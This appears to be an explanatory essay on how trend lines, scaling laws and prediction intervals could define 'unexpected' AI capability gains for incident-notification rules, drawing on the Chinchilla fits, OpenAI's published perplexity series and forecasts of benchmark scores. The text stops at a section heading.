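# Trend-line extrapolation as a baseline for unexpected AI capability gains

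## Judging surprise against a trend

In trend-line extrapolation, analysts fit a line to past measurements of a technology and extend it to predict the next measurement. For artificial intelligence, the measurements may be a model's error during training, its test scores, or the length of the tasks it can complete. Rules on AI could use such a line to define how "unexpected" a capability gain is by how far it departs from the value on the line.

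"Unexpected" needs a definition because governments may soon write the word into agreements. After a summit in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to establish a channel for communicating about dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems that oblige major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Much of the wording is still open because, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report dangerous capabilities. Karson and Koh had earlier proposed a similar channel in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Their definition of an incident includes "unexpected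 behavior" of an AI system but doesn't state whose expectation counts. This vagueness matters less in their proposal because the definition also requires a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent response. A duty to report capability gains before any harm has occurred could not rely on that second condition.

Some reporting triggers avoid the problem by leaving expectations out. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends that technical teams report at fixed intervals, whenever they scale up computation by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a predefined list. But a list covers only what its drafters foresaw, and a quarterly report can arrive months late. Requiring companies to report surprises would fill part of that gap, but only if someone has written down what was expected. Otherwise a company whose staff privately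 expected a jump can honestly report nothing, while one with low forecasts has to report every release. If a trend line's data and fitting rule are published, two parties who distrust each other can compute the same expected value.

### Residuals and months ahead of trend

Researchers measure a language model's progress by its loss and its downstream scores. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) of text. Researchers cannot tell from a lower loss alone which tasks the model has learned to do. A downstream score measures performance on a task that people care about, such as answering exam questions or repairing software. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule. On MMLU, a benchmark of questions from many academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, according to *Why it's getting harder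 to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

The trend baseline is the value that a line through earlier results predicts for a new model. The residual is the observed result minus that baseline. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the best models have gained one point a month on some index for several years, and that the line puts the next model at 150. The model scores 155. Its residual is 5 points. The trend takes five months to cover 5 points, so the model is five months ahead of trend. (For loss, where lower is better, the sign flips.)

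The research group AI Impacts used nearly the same conversion in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of cases from the history of technology. In its illustration, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, so the expected value today is 610. A development that takes it to 800 leaves a residual of 190 units, or 95 years of progress. Expressing surprise as time makes measures with different units comparable, and it suits governments, which plan in months and years. But it misleads when the old trend was almost flat. AI Impacts credits Columbus's second voyage, at an average of 5.8 knots, with 1,465 years of progress in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, more because the earlier trend was slow than because the ship was fast.

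Analysts plot measures that grow exponentially on a logarithmic scale, which gives equal space to equal multiples. The distance from one minute to two is the same as the distance from one hour to two, and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The best-known chart from the evaluation organisation METR uses this scale to show how long a human programmer would need for the tasks that each model can complete: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, in Lee's rounded figures. Analysts usually quote the slope of such a line as a doubling time. Going from 4 minutes to 3 hours takes about five and a half doublings, which over 29 months gives a doubling time of a little over five months, though a proper fit would use many more than two models. A residual on this scale is a ratio, and a model that completes tasks twice as long as the line predicts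 is one doubling time ahead of trend.

The choice of trend curve can decide whether a gain counts as a surprise. AI Impacts examined the largest warships of the Royal Navy between 1637 and 1876. Assuming linear or exponential progress, it found eleven jumps in tonnage of between ten and a hundred years, but no jump exceeded ten years when it fitted a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian ship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend and 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one, depending on the measure of size. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts says that it uses judgment to decide how to extrapolate. That is tolerable in historical research, but a company under a legal duty has a motive to prefer whichever curve makes its new model look ordinary. A notification trigger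 (the written condition that obliges a company or state to report) therefore has to fix the curve before the model exists.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

Individual models rarely lie exactly on the trend line, so a residual is hard to interpret without knowing how far models usually are from it. A prediction interval gives the range in which the next single observation should fall with a stated probability, usually 95%, whereas a confidence interval gives the uncertainty of an estimated quantity, here the height of the line.

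If the trend line for the made-up index is fitted to twenty models released two months apart, and scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of 3 points, then the 95% confidence interval for the trend at the next release runs from about 147 to 153. The 95% prediction interval for the new model's score runs from about 143 to 157. A model that scores 155 is outside the confidence interval but inside the prediction interval. The underlying trend very probably does not pass through 155, but even with no change of pace, about 7% of new models would score at least that far above the line because models differ.

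A confidence interval can shrink towards nothing as observations accumulate, but a prediction interval cannot, as Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* explains, because its formula also includes the scatter of individual observations. In the example, the prediction interval would keep a margin of about 6 points on either side even with unlimited data on past models. UT Austin's *Using confidence intervals when prediction intervals are needed* describes confusing the two as a common mistake, and a regulator who made it would receive many reports about ordinary models.

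Even the wider interval understates the uncertainty. Penn State restricts the formula to cases within the range of the data, with errors that are independent and normally distributed. The next model always falls outside that range because it comes after the last date on the chart. Successive models from one company also share methods and data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

### Compute or calendar

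The vertical axis of a trend chart shows capability. The horizontal axis can show either the date or the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer used to train the model. Suppose that, while the made-up index gained its point a month, developers multiplied their training compute tenfold every 20 months. Each tenfold increase then went with 20 points. Two models appear on a day for which the calendar line predicts 150:

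| | Training compute | Score | Residual on the compute line | Residual on the calendar line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | ten times the usual amount for the date | 170 | 0 | +20 (20 months ahead) |
| Model B | one tenth of the usual amount for the date | 150 | +20 | 0 |

The developer of Model A spent far more on compute than anyone had before. The model performs about as well as the compute trend predicts, but that puts it far above the trend over time. The developer of Model B found a much more efficient method and used it to save money, so the model is in line with the trend over time but performs far better than its compute would predict.

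Plotting loss or task scores against compute therefore reveals changes in method but not changes in spending. Plotting benchmark scores or task lengths against the date reveals changes in the combined pace of spending and method, but doesn't separate the two, and it misses a more efficient method if the developer uses it to spend less. A regulator still has reason to worry about Model B. If its developer spends the usual amount next time, the index could rise by 20 points at once, and only the compute line would have signaled this in advance.

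Effective compute is one attempt to combine the two axes. It counts gains in algorithmic efficiency as if they were additional computation, and Hastings-Woodhouse therefore regards it as a better proxy for capability than pre-training compute alone. However, once an evaluator credits Model B with its tenfold efficiency, the model moves to the right on the chart and lands on the line. The unexpected gain then shows up as higher effective compute instead of as a residual, so only a rule about growth in effective compute would detect it.

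Real models are harder to place than A and B. Anthropic released Claude Mythos to a limited group in spring 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the model represented about six months of progress in two months, based on Anthropic's chart of its internal capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. He considers an unusually large increase in training compute among the most plausible explanations, because Mythos costs about five times more to use, which suggests that it is about five times larger. If that is right, Mythos was well ahead for its date but may have been ordinary for its compute, though price is only indirect evidence of compute.

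Whether Mythos is ahead of trend for its release date depends on which models the trend line is fitted to. Outside estimates put it roughly on trend on the public index from the research organisation Epoch AI, which covers all the leading developers. Todd suspects that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, but the outside estimates rescale Anthropic's own data, so much of the difference probably comes from the comparison group. Todd also notes that Anthropic had been lagging on Epoch's index, and a company that catches up with its rivals jumps above its own trend while only reaching the industry's.

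### Jumps, changes of slope and measurement errors

A large residual can come from a one-off jump that leaves the rate of progress as it was, from a lasting change in that rate, or from an error of measurement. Epidemiologists sort out similar possibilities when they ask whether a new law altered a trend in public health. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, treat the old trend, continued past the date of the law, as the expected course of events. Their equation, with the correction that Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) made in their *Corrigendum to* the tutorial, is

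Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Here Y is the outcome at time T, T₀ is the date of the change, and X is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The coefficient β₁ is the old slope, β₂ is the size of the jump at T₀, and β₃ is the change in slope. The worked example models Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places as a jump with no change in slope. Hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11%.

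When AI progress jumps without a change of slope, a model five months ahead of trend is followed by models that are also five months ahead. If the slope steepens, the lead keeps growing, so a doubled rate of progress puts the frontier a year ahead of the old trend after a year. A jump and a change of slope can also occur together. AI Impacts found that a superconductor discovered in 1987 represented a 140-year jump in maximum operating temperature, and that the rate of progress then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin per year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps before they answer, also made a one-off jump and then followed a trend about two to three times as steep as that of other models. This pattern appeared on three of the four measures that Epoch AI tested.

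We cannot tell which of these has happened from a single new model, because the equation has two unknowns after T₀, and any number of combinations of β₂ and β₃ fit one observation. A company can therefore report the size of a residual as soon as it finds one, but has to wait for later releases to learn whether the slope has changed. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise against choosing between the explanations by which fits best, because someone who picks a model to suit the data is more likely to mistake random fluctuation for an effect.

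Measurement error can look like either kind of real change. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, twice the estimate for the previous leader from two months earlier. If the doubling time is six months, that is six months of progress in two. But Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or about 22 months of progress at the same rate. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so little remained to set an upper bound on its ability. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

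Errors in a benchmark can also hide a jump. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain mistakes, so legitimate scores top out near 93%, and near that ceiling even a far better model would score only slightly higher than its predecessors. Analysts can also create a false acceleration by holding the record score flat between releases. The curve then lags behind the underlying trend when releases are rare, and it steepens as more frequent releases shrink the lag, even if the underlying trend hasn't changed. Epoch AI guarded against this by also running its analysis with values interpolated between releases. In public health, Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn about changes in how hospitals record data, especially when those changes coincide with the event under study. Revisions to a benchmark can distort a capability trend in the same way.

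Whether a trend line can support a duty to notify depends on how far ahead that kind of line has predicted results its authors had not yet seen, and on how large a departure from it should count. Lowering the threshold means fewer real jumps go unreported but produces more false alarms.

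## Training experiments that predict loss from compute

To predict a large model's loss before training it, researchers can train many small models on varying amounts of text, fit a curve to the losses, and extend the curve to the larger model. They call the fitted formula a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early example in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss fell smoothly as they increased model size, text and compute. They advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text.

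In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind departed from the 2020 advice by recommending that model size and the amount of training text grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same compute. A trend baseline built on the 2020 advice would have assumed large models trained on too little text.

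### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their training runs in one equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because no model can predict every word people write. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited text. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

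For Chinchilla, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, here about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. If a developer had ten times that compute and split the increase evenly, both N and D would grow by a factor of the square root of ten, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The two terms would fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the predicted loss would be 1.86. Another tenfold increase in compute would lower it to 1.81.

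Each of these small differences requires ten times more compute than the last. If a model reached a loss of 1.81 on a budget for which the formula predicts 1.86, the residual would be only 0.05, but the model would have matched the loss predicted for a budget ten times larger. An error of a few hundredths in the baseline can therefore hide a major advance in method or make one appear where there was none.

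### The Chinchilla replication

Finding the five constants requires a numerical search. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes a search for the values that minimise the average gap between the logarithms of predicted and observed loss, with a penalty that gives outlying runs less weight than squared errors would. Because such a search can get stuck on a poor solution, it starts from each of the 4,500 points on a grid and keeps the best result.

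Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, repeated the fit on data reconstructed from the plots in the original paper. They could not reproduce the published constants, and the published curve fitted the reconstructed data badly. The curve also disagreed with the original paper's two other estimation methods. If a developer chooses N and D to minimise loss for a given compute C, the best model size grows in proportion to C^a, where a = β/(α + β). The published exponents give a = 0.45, which means that the amount of training text should grow faster than model size. The refitted exponents instead agree with the original paper's main recommendation, which corresponds to a = 0.5.

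| | E | A | α | B | β | Loss at Chinchilla's size and data | Loss with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085 | 0.3658 | 1.97 | 1.92 |

The two formulas were fitted to the same experiments, and their predicted losses for Chinchilla differ by less than 0.04. The gap widens as compute increases because the refitted formula levels off at a higher loss. The published formula predicts a loss of 1.86 at ten times Chinchilla's compute, but under the refitted formula, reaching that loss would take on the order of a thousand times. A regulator using the refitted formula would therefore be very surprised by a model that reached 1.86 with ten times Chinchilla's compute, even though the published formula predicts that result.

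Hoffmann and colleagues also reported very narrow confidence intervals. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals this narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs, while the original team probably ran fewer than 500. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the published intervals are about 35 times too narrow. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovers 115 runs from the vector graphics of a figure and gives an interval for *a* that is about 0.045 wide, compared with roughly 0.001 in the original. Its central estimate is 0.50, which still supports the practical advice to scale model and text together.

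Besiroglu and colleagues found that the search had stopped before it reached the best fit because the quantity it was minimising was poorly scaled. A search program typically stops once a further step improves the result by less than a fixed tolerance, and if all the values are tiny, it meets that condition too soon. The 2026 check reproduced the narrow intervals with a common shortcut in bootstrapping, a method that estimates an interval by refitting the curve to many random samples of the researchers' own runs. The shortcut is to start every refit from the existing fit. The results then barely change, and the researchers mistake this for precision.

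Besiroglu and colleagues also report that the constants printed in the paper were rounded from those in its source file, and that the rounding substantially biased the predictions. In the example above, D is so large that rounding β from 0.285 to 0.28 raises the data term by 15%, or about 0.02, which is more than a quarter of the gain from ten times the compute.

The original interval would have made ordinary results look like evidence of a new training method. For example, a new experiment that put a at 0.01 above the published estimate would have fallen far outside the published interval, but inside an interval of the corrected width around the same estimate. Although the team was expert and the paper widely read, the correction came two years later, from outsiders who had to measure dots on a chart. A notification trigger that relies on a scaling law should therefore require the developer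 to hand over the individual runs and the unrounded constants, so that someone else can refit the curve before the next model arrives. The trigger also needs a prediction interval for the next model's loss, which is wider than even a correct interval for a constant.

### OpenAI's loss series

Leading developers usually keep the losses of their largest models secret. But in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed the log-perplexity of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onward. A base model has been pretrained on a large body of text but not yet trained further for particular uses. Log-perplexity is the same as loss, because perplexity is the exponential of loss. OpenAI measures it on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining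 metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

The table gives the values that Pachocki states in the text and one that Microsoft published in response. The third column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically assigned to the token that came next, assuming the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Capability that Pachocki associates with it |
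|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | none given |
| Unnamed OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | new results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

All of these are far below the 1.94 of the Chinchilla example. The gap doesn't measure how much better the models are, because code is more repetitive than general text and the two teams split their text into tokens differently.

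Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, notes that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large. An unreleased internal OpenAI model has an even lower loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected lines to the series, excluding the internal model. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

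Capabilities kept improving during the flat years. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the length of programming tasks that OpenAI's models could complete grew roughly 45-fold on METR's chart. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in its index of benchmark scores to April 2024, in the middle of those years. Most of the gains must have come from what developers did after pretraining, when they trained models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers and taught them to reason at length before answering. None of this shows up in a base model's loss. OpenAI concedes that reasoning in steps doesn't reduce perplexity, even though it greatly increases what a model can do.

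Pachocki nevertheless regards loss as the more fundamental measure. In his account, pretraining creates latent abilities and later training brings them out. GPT-4 reasoned in steps well enough to make further training in that skill worthwhile, and that training produced the modern reasoning models. He may well be right about the causes, but a notification trigger based on OpenAI's loss would not have fired while its models learned to complete far longer tasks. A government would have learned only that the latent abilities behind those gains were present from early 2023.

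The same trigger would have fired by a wide margin in 2026. An analyst who extended the older line would have expected loss to fall by about 0.01 in the six months after February, but at the newer fitted rate it fell by about 0.08. Dividing the residual of 0.067 by the old rate of 0.022 a year puts the models about three years ahead of trend. As with Columbus's second voyage, much of that lead comes from the flatness of the earlier line. That line also summarizes the early decline poorly, because most of the decline came at the start. Loss dropped by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, more than the line covers in three and a half years, and then barely fell for the rest of the earlier period. If the series began at GPT-4, the old trend would probably be flatter still and the slope ratio higher. The fall in loss is therefore a more reliable measure of the surprise than the slope ratio or the time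 ahead of trend.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series as evidence that pretraining still delivers gains. The 2026 numbers clearly support him, unless they are an artefact of measurement. The flat years are harder to interpret. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5 was an exception to the flat trend and attributes this to its larger size. This suggests that OpenAI could have lowered its models' loss earlier by training larger ones, but mostly chose to spend its effort elsewhere.

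OpenAI's chart plots loss against date rather than compute, so it cannot show whether the 2026 models had lower loss than a scaling law would predict. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation, although he says AI systems made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. Outsiders would need to know each model's training compute to check how much each of these factors contributed.

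### Perplexity as a shared limit

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and that they cross a limit only after reaching a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. His example is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He worries most about AI systems doing research on pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. Then, after an upgrade to the model at 0.76, they suddenly began solving one problem after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and that progress on monitoring would probably not keep up.

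Unlike a trigger for unexpected gains, a limit of this kind is a fixed level, so it can be applied without agreement on a forecast. Developers would use a trend line only to estimate how long they have before reaching the limit. From 0.76, a developer would reach 0.70 in about five months at the recent rate and in almost three years at the earlier one. A limit on loss also has an advantage over a limit on compute, because a more efficient training method lowers the loss without using more compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, made this argument in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

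Log-perplexity is hard to compare between models because it is an average per token, and tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) differ. Suppose one model's tokenizer cuts a file into 250 tokens and the model's average loss is 0.90, for a total of 225. If another model predicts the file equally well but its tokenizer cuts the file into 225 longer tokens, its total is also 225 but its average is 1.00. Dividing the total by the length of the file in bytes removes the discrepancy. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting this figure, known as bits per byte, when companies use different tokenizers.

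Tokenizers may have distorted OpenAI's own series too. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published values don't correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer cut OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. That increase would offset more than two years of progress at the slow rate, so the tokenizer change could account for part of the flat stretch. It could not by itself explain the steep fall in 2026, which came long after GPT-4o.

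Differences in data are harder to correct for. Developers train on different mixtures of text, and a model that has seen more code will predict code better without necessarily being better at anything else. Pachocki says that GPT-2 and GPT-3 should not be judged by how well they predict code, given what they were trained on. He suggests measuring old and new models together on general text, which would also be a useful check on the 2026 acceleration. A binding limit would make the problem worse, because a developer could keep its score on a code test above the limit by training on less code while the model improved in other fields.

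Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. A small test set makes each score less certain, but OpenAI tests all its models on the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises every score and its effect largely cancels out when the models are compared. Random error of that sort is unlikely to have caused a fall as large as the one in 2026. A systematic error, such as later training data resembling the test set more closely, would not cancel out, and only someone with access to both the training data and the test set could look for it.

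There is no agreed way to convert loss into a level of danger, even if the loss is measured perfectly. Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki himself says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Mowshowitz asks how much of the apparent link between loss and mathematical ability exists only because everything about the models improved over the same years. The series can't settle that question because it covers a single historical sequence of models from one company.

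OpenAI doesn't know the floor for loss on its test set, meaning the lowest value it can reach, and this adds to the uncertainty. Pachocki expects that near the floor, small reductions in loss will correspond to large gains in intelligence. If the floor were 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same move would remove about a sixth. In the Chinchilla formula, the floor is the constant E, which two fits to the same experiments put at 1.69 and 1.82. The difference between those estimates is larger than the drop from 0.76 to 0.68, even though the project had hundreds of controlled runs.

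Microsoft gave the most practical reply to these objections by measuring its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. It reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mowshowitz argues that developers should start publishing even before their numbers are comparable, because how loss changes across one company's models is already informative. He calls on Anthropic to do the same, but thinks securities law may prevent it until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends.

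PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. According to Reuters, as relayed in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal also doesn't specify how anyone would measure the safety milestone or who would verify it. Verifying the loss would be awkward too, because Microsoft could report a comparable number only after OpenAI shared its test set, and a company that has the test set can train on it.

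## Training experiments that predict task scores

Because loss alone doesn't show what a model can do, some researchers also test their small models on a benchmark and extrapolate the scores to the large model. This gives a trend baseline in units that people outside the lab can understand, such as the share of science questions answered correctly, and a developer can calculate it before training the large model. Some teams predict loss from compute and then the score from loss, while others predict the score directly from compute.

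### From compute to loss to score

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the scores of two models from the openly published OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. They first trained 16 small "ladder" models with the same architecture and text mixture. These models covered every combination of four sizes (190 million to 1.3 billion parameters) and four amounts of text (20 to 200 tokens per parameter).

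The first stage uses the Chinchilla formula but applies it to a different loss. Instead of the average error on general text, L is the task loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer to a benchmark question, per byte of the answer. The second stage converts task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

Accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

In this formula, b is the score from guessing, a is the difference between b and the highest possible score, and L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between those two. The constant k sets the curve's steepness and is negative because scores rise as loss falls. The team fitted the curve to about 1,400 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They also added an artificial point at which zero loss gives 100% accuracy, partly because the small models do badly on some tasks, so the top of the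 curve is partly an assumption.

The two target models used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model. Across eight benchmarks, the forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. They were within 2 points on four benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short description. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the predicted accuracy was about 17% too low for both models. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the compute of the two targets, so requiring a developer to file such a forecast before a large training run would add little to the cost of the run.

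Bhagia and colleagues also found a way to tell in advance which forecasts would be poor. They measured how much the loss of their largest ladder model fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. Benchmarks with larger fluctuations tended to have larger errors in predicted accuracy (correlation 0.82). Small benchmarks also add noise. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, and a model with a true accuracy of 50% would score anywhere from about 46% to 54% on a random set of that size. Drafters of a notification trigger could check both loss fluctuation and benchmark size to exclude unsuitable benchmarks before seeing the next model's scores.

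The question format also limits the method. The team counted an answer as correct if the model assigned its text a higher probability than the text of the alternatives. In the more familiar format, the model is given all the options and has to name a letter. Models need several billion parameters to do this better than guessing, so the scores of most ladder models would have shown no trend to extrapolate.

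*Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* (Chen et al., 2024) uses pretraining loss as the intermediate step instead of a task-specific loss. One version of the method predicts a separate loss for each source of text, then uses a small neural network to turn these losses into a score. It predicted most benchmark scores of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to within 10%, across various mixtures of text. But the team used one 3-billion-parameter model to make the forecasts, so the larger target was only a little over twice the size of that model.

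*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a much longer extrapolation for the largest Llama 3 model. It describes small training runs of between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, and a forecast over four orders of magnitude that only slightly underestimated the final score. According to Bhagia and colleagues, this forecast covered a single benchmark, ARC-Challenge. Meta also fitted the second stage partly to older models that had used more compute than the small runs, so only the loss forecast had to extend so far beyond the data.

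### How the S-curve magnifies errors

An S-curve turns equal errors in loss into very unequal errors in accuracy. In a made-up example, x is a measure of ability that rises as loss falls, and accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). The table shows what happens if the forecast of x is 0.5 too high or too low.

| Forecast of x | Forecast accuracy | Accuracy if x turns out 0.5 lower | Accuracy if x turns out 0.5 higher |
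|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| −1 | 12% | 5% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 98% | 95% | 99% |

The same error in predicted loss leaves a 46-point range of possible scores in the middle of the curve, from 27% to 73%, but a range of only about 4 points at either end. A forecaster tested on an almost solved benchmark will therefore look more accurate than one tested on a half-solved benchmark, even if both predicted the loss equally well.

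A trigger that fires whenever a score is 10 points above the baseline would produce many false alarms in the middle of this curve, and it could never fire near the top, where fewer than 10 points remain. A better method would be to set the margin in units of x and convert it into a range of scores for each forecast. At the extremes, however, small changes in the score correspond to large changes in x. Going from 98% to 99% takes an increase of 0.35 in x, compared with only 0.02 for going from 50% to 51%. Near the ceiling, a few wrongly marked questions could therefore look like a large advance.

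Some errors in the OLMo 2 forecasts grew between the stages, and others shrank. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the predicted loss on ARC-Challenge was off by 7%, and the predicted accuracy by 17%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the loss forecast was off by 12%, but the resulting accuracy forecast was off by only 4%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the error was 11% in the first stage and 4% in the second, but under 2% in the final forecast because the two errors partly cancelled. The final error alone would make the BoolQ forecast look like one of the best.

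### Directly from compute to score

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the intermediate step does more harm than good. The team, at Apple, relates accuracy directly to training compute C with two fitted constants per benchmark:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

Q is accuracy adjusted for guessing. On a test with four options, guessing gives 25%, so a score of 55% is 30 points above chance out of a possible 75, and Q is 0.40. If α were 0.2 (a value made up for illustration), ten times the compute would multiply −log(Q) by 0.63, raising Q to 0.56 and the score to 67%. The formula has no equivalent of the constant E in the Chinchilla formula, because it assumes that a model with unlimited compute would answer every question correctly. Since many benchmarks contain faulty questions, the paper also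 offers a version with a lower ceiling.

The study covers 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main test, the team fitted the constants to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The error averaged 2.0 points across twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 points on GSM8K (grade-school math word problems). A more flexible formula, which lets the trend bend once, fitted the existing runs more closely but predicted the larger models' scores slightly less well, with an average error of 2.5 points.

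An average error of 2 points could hide, or be mistaken for, a new method that is as good as having 1.5 times the compute. In the example above, 6.7 times the compute would raise the score from 55% to 65%, and reaching 67% would normally require ten times the compute, which is 1.5 times as much as reaching 65%. A trigger built on this baseline could detect a method equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, but not one that reduces the compute needed by 20%.

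Krajewski and colleagues applied two-stage methods to their own data and got average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, depending on the shape of the second curve. The direct formula's average error was 1.5 points in this comparison, but 2.0 in their main test. They attribute the two-stage methods' larger errors to errors that compound from one stage to the next. Bhagia and colleagues had found that predicting accuracy from model size and data in a single step was less accurate than using two stages, with an average error above 30 points.

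Much of this conflict probably comes from the design of the tests. The Apple team adjusted scores for guessing, kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters constant in its main test, and extrapolated less than sevenfold. The OLMo 2 targets were 80 and 200 times beyond the largest ladder model. They were also trained on roughly 570 and 380 tokens per parameter, while no ladder model had gone above 200. Unsurprisingly, each team's preferred method did better on the data for which the team had developed it. I would not treat either result as general, and a regulator shouldn't either. A trigger has to specify both the method and its measured error on the same benchmark at the same extrapolation distance.

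### Why wrong answers matter

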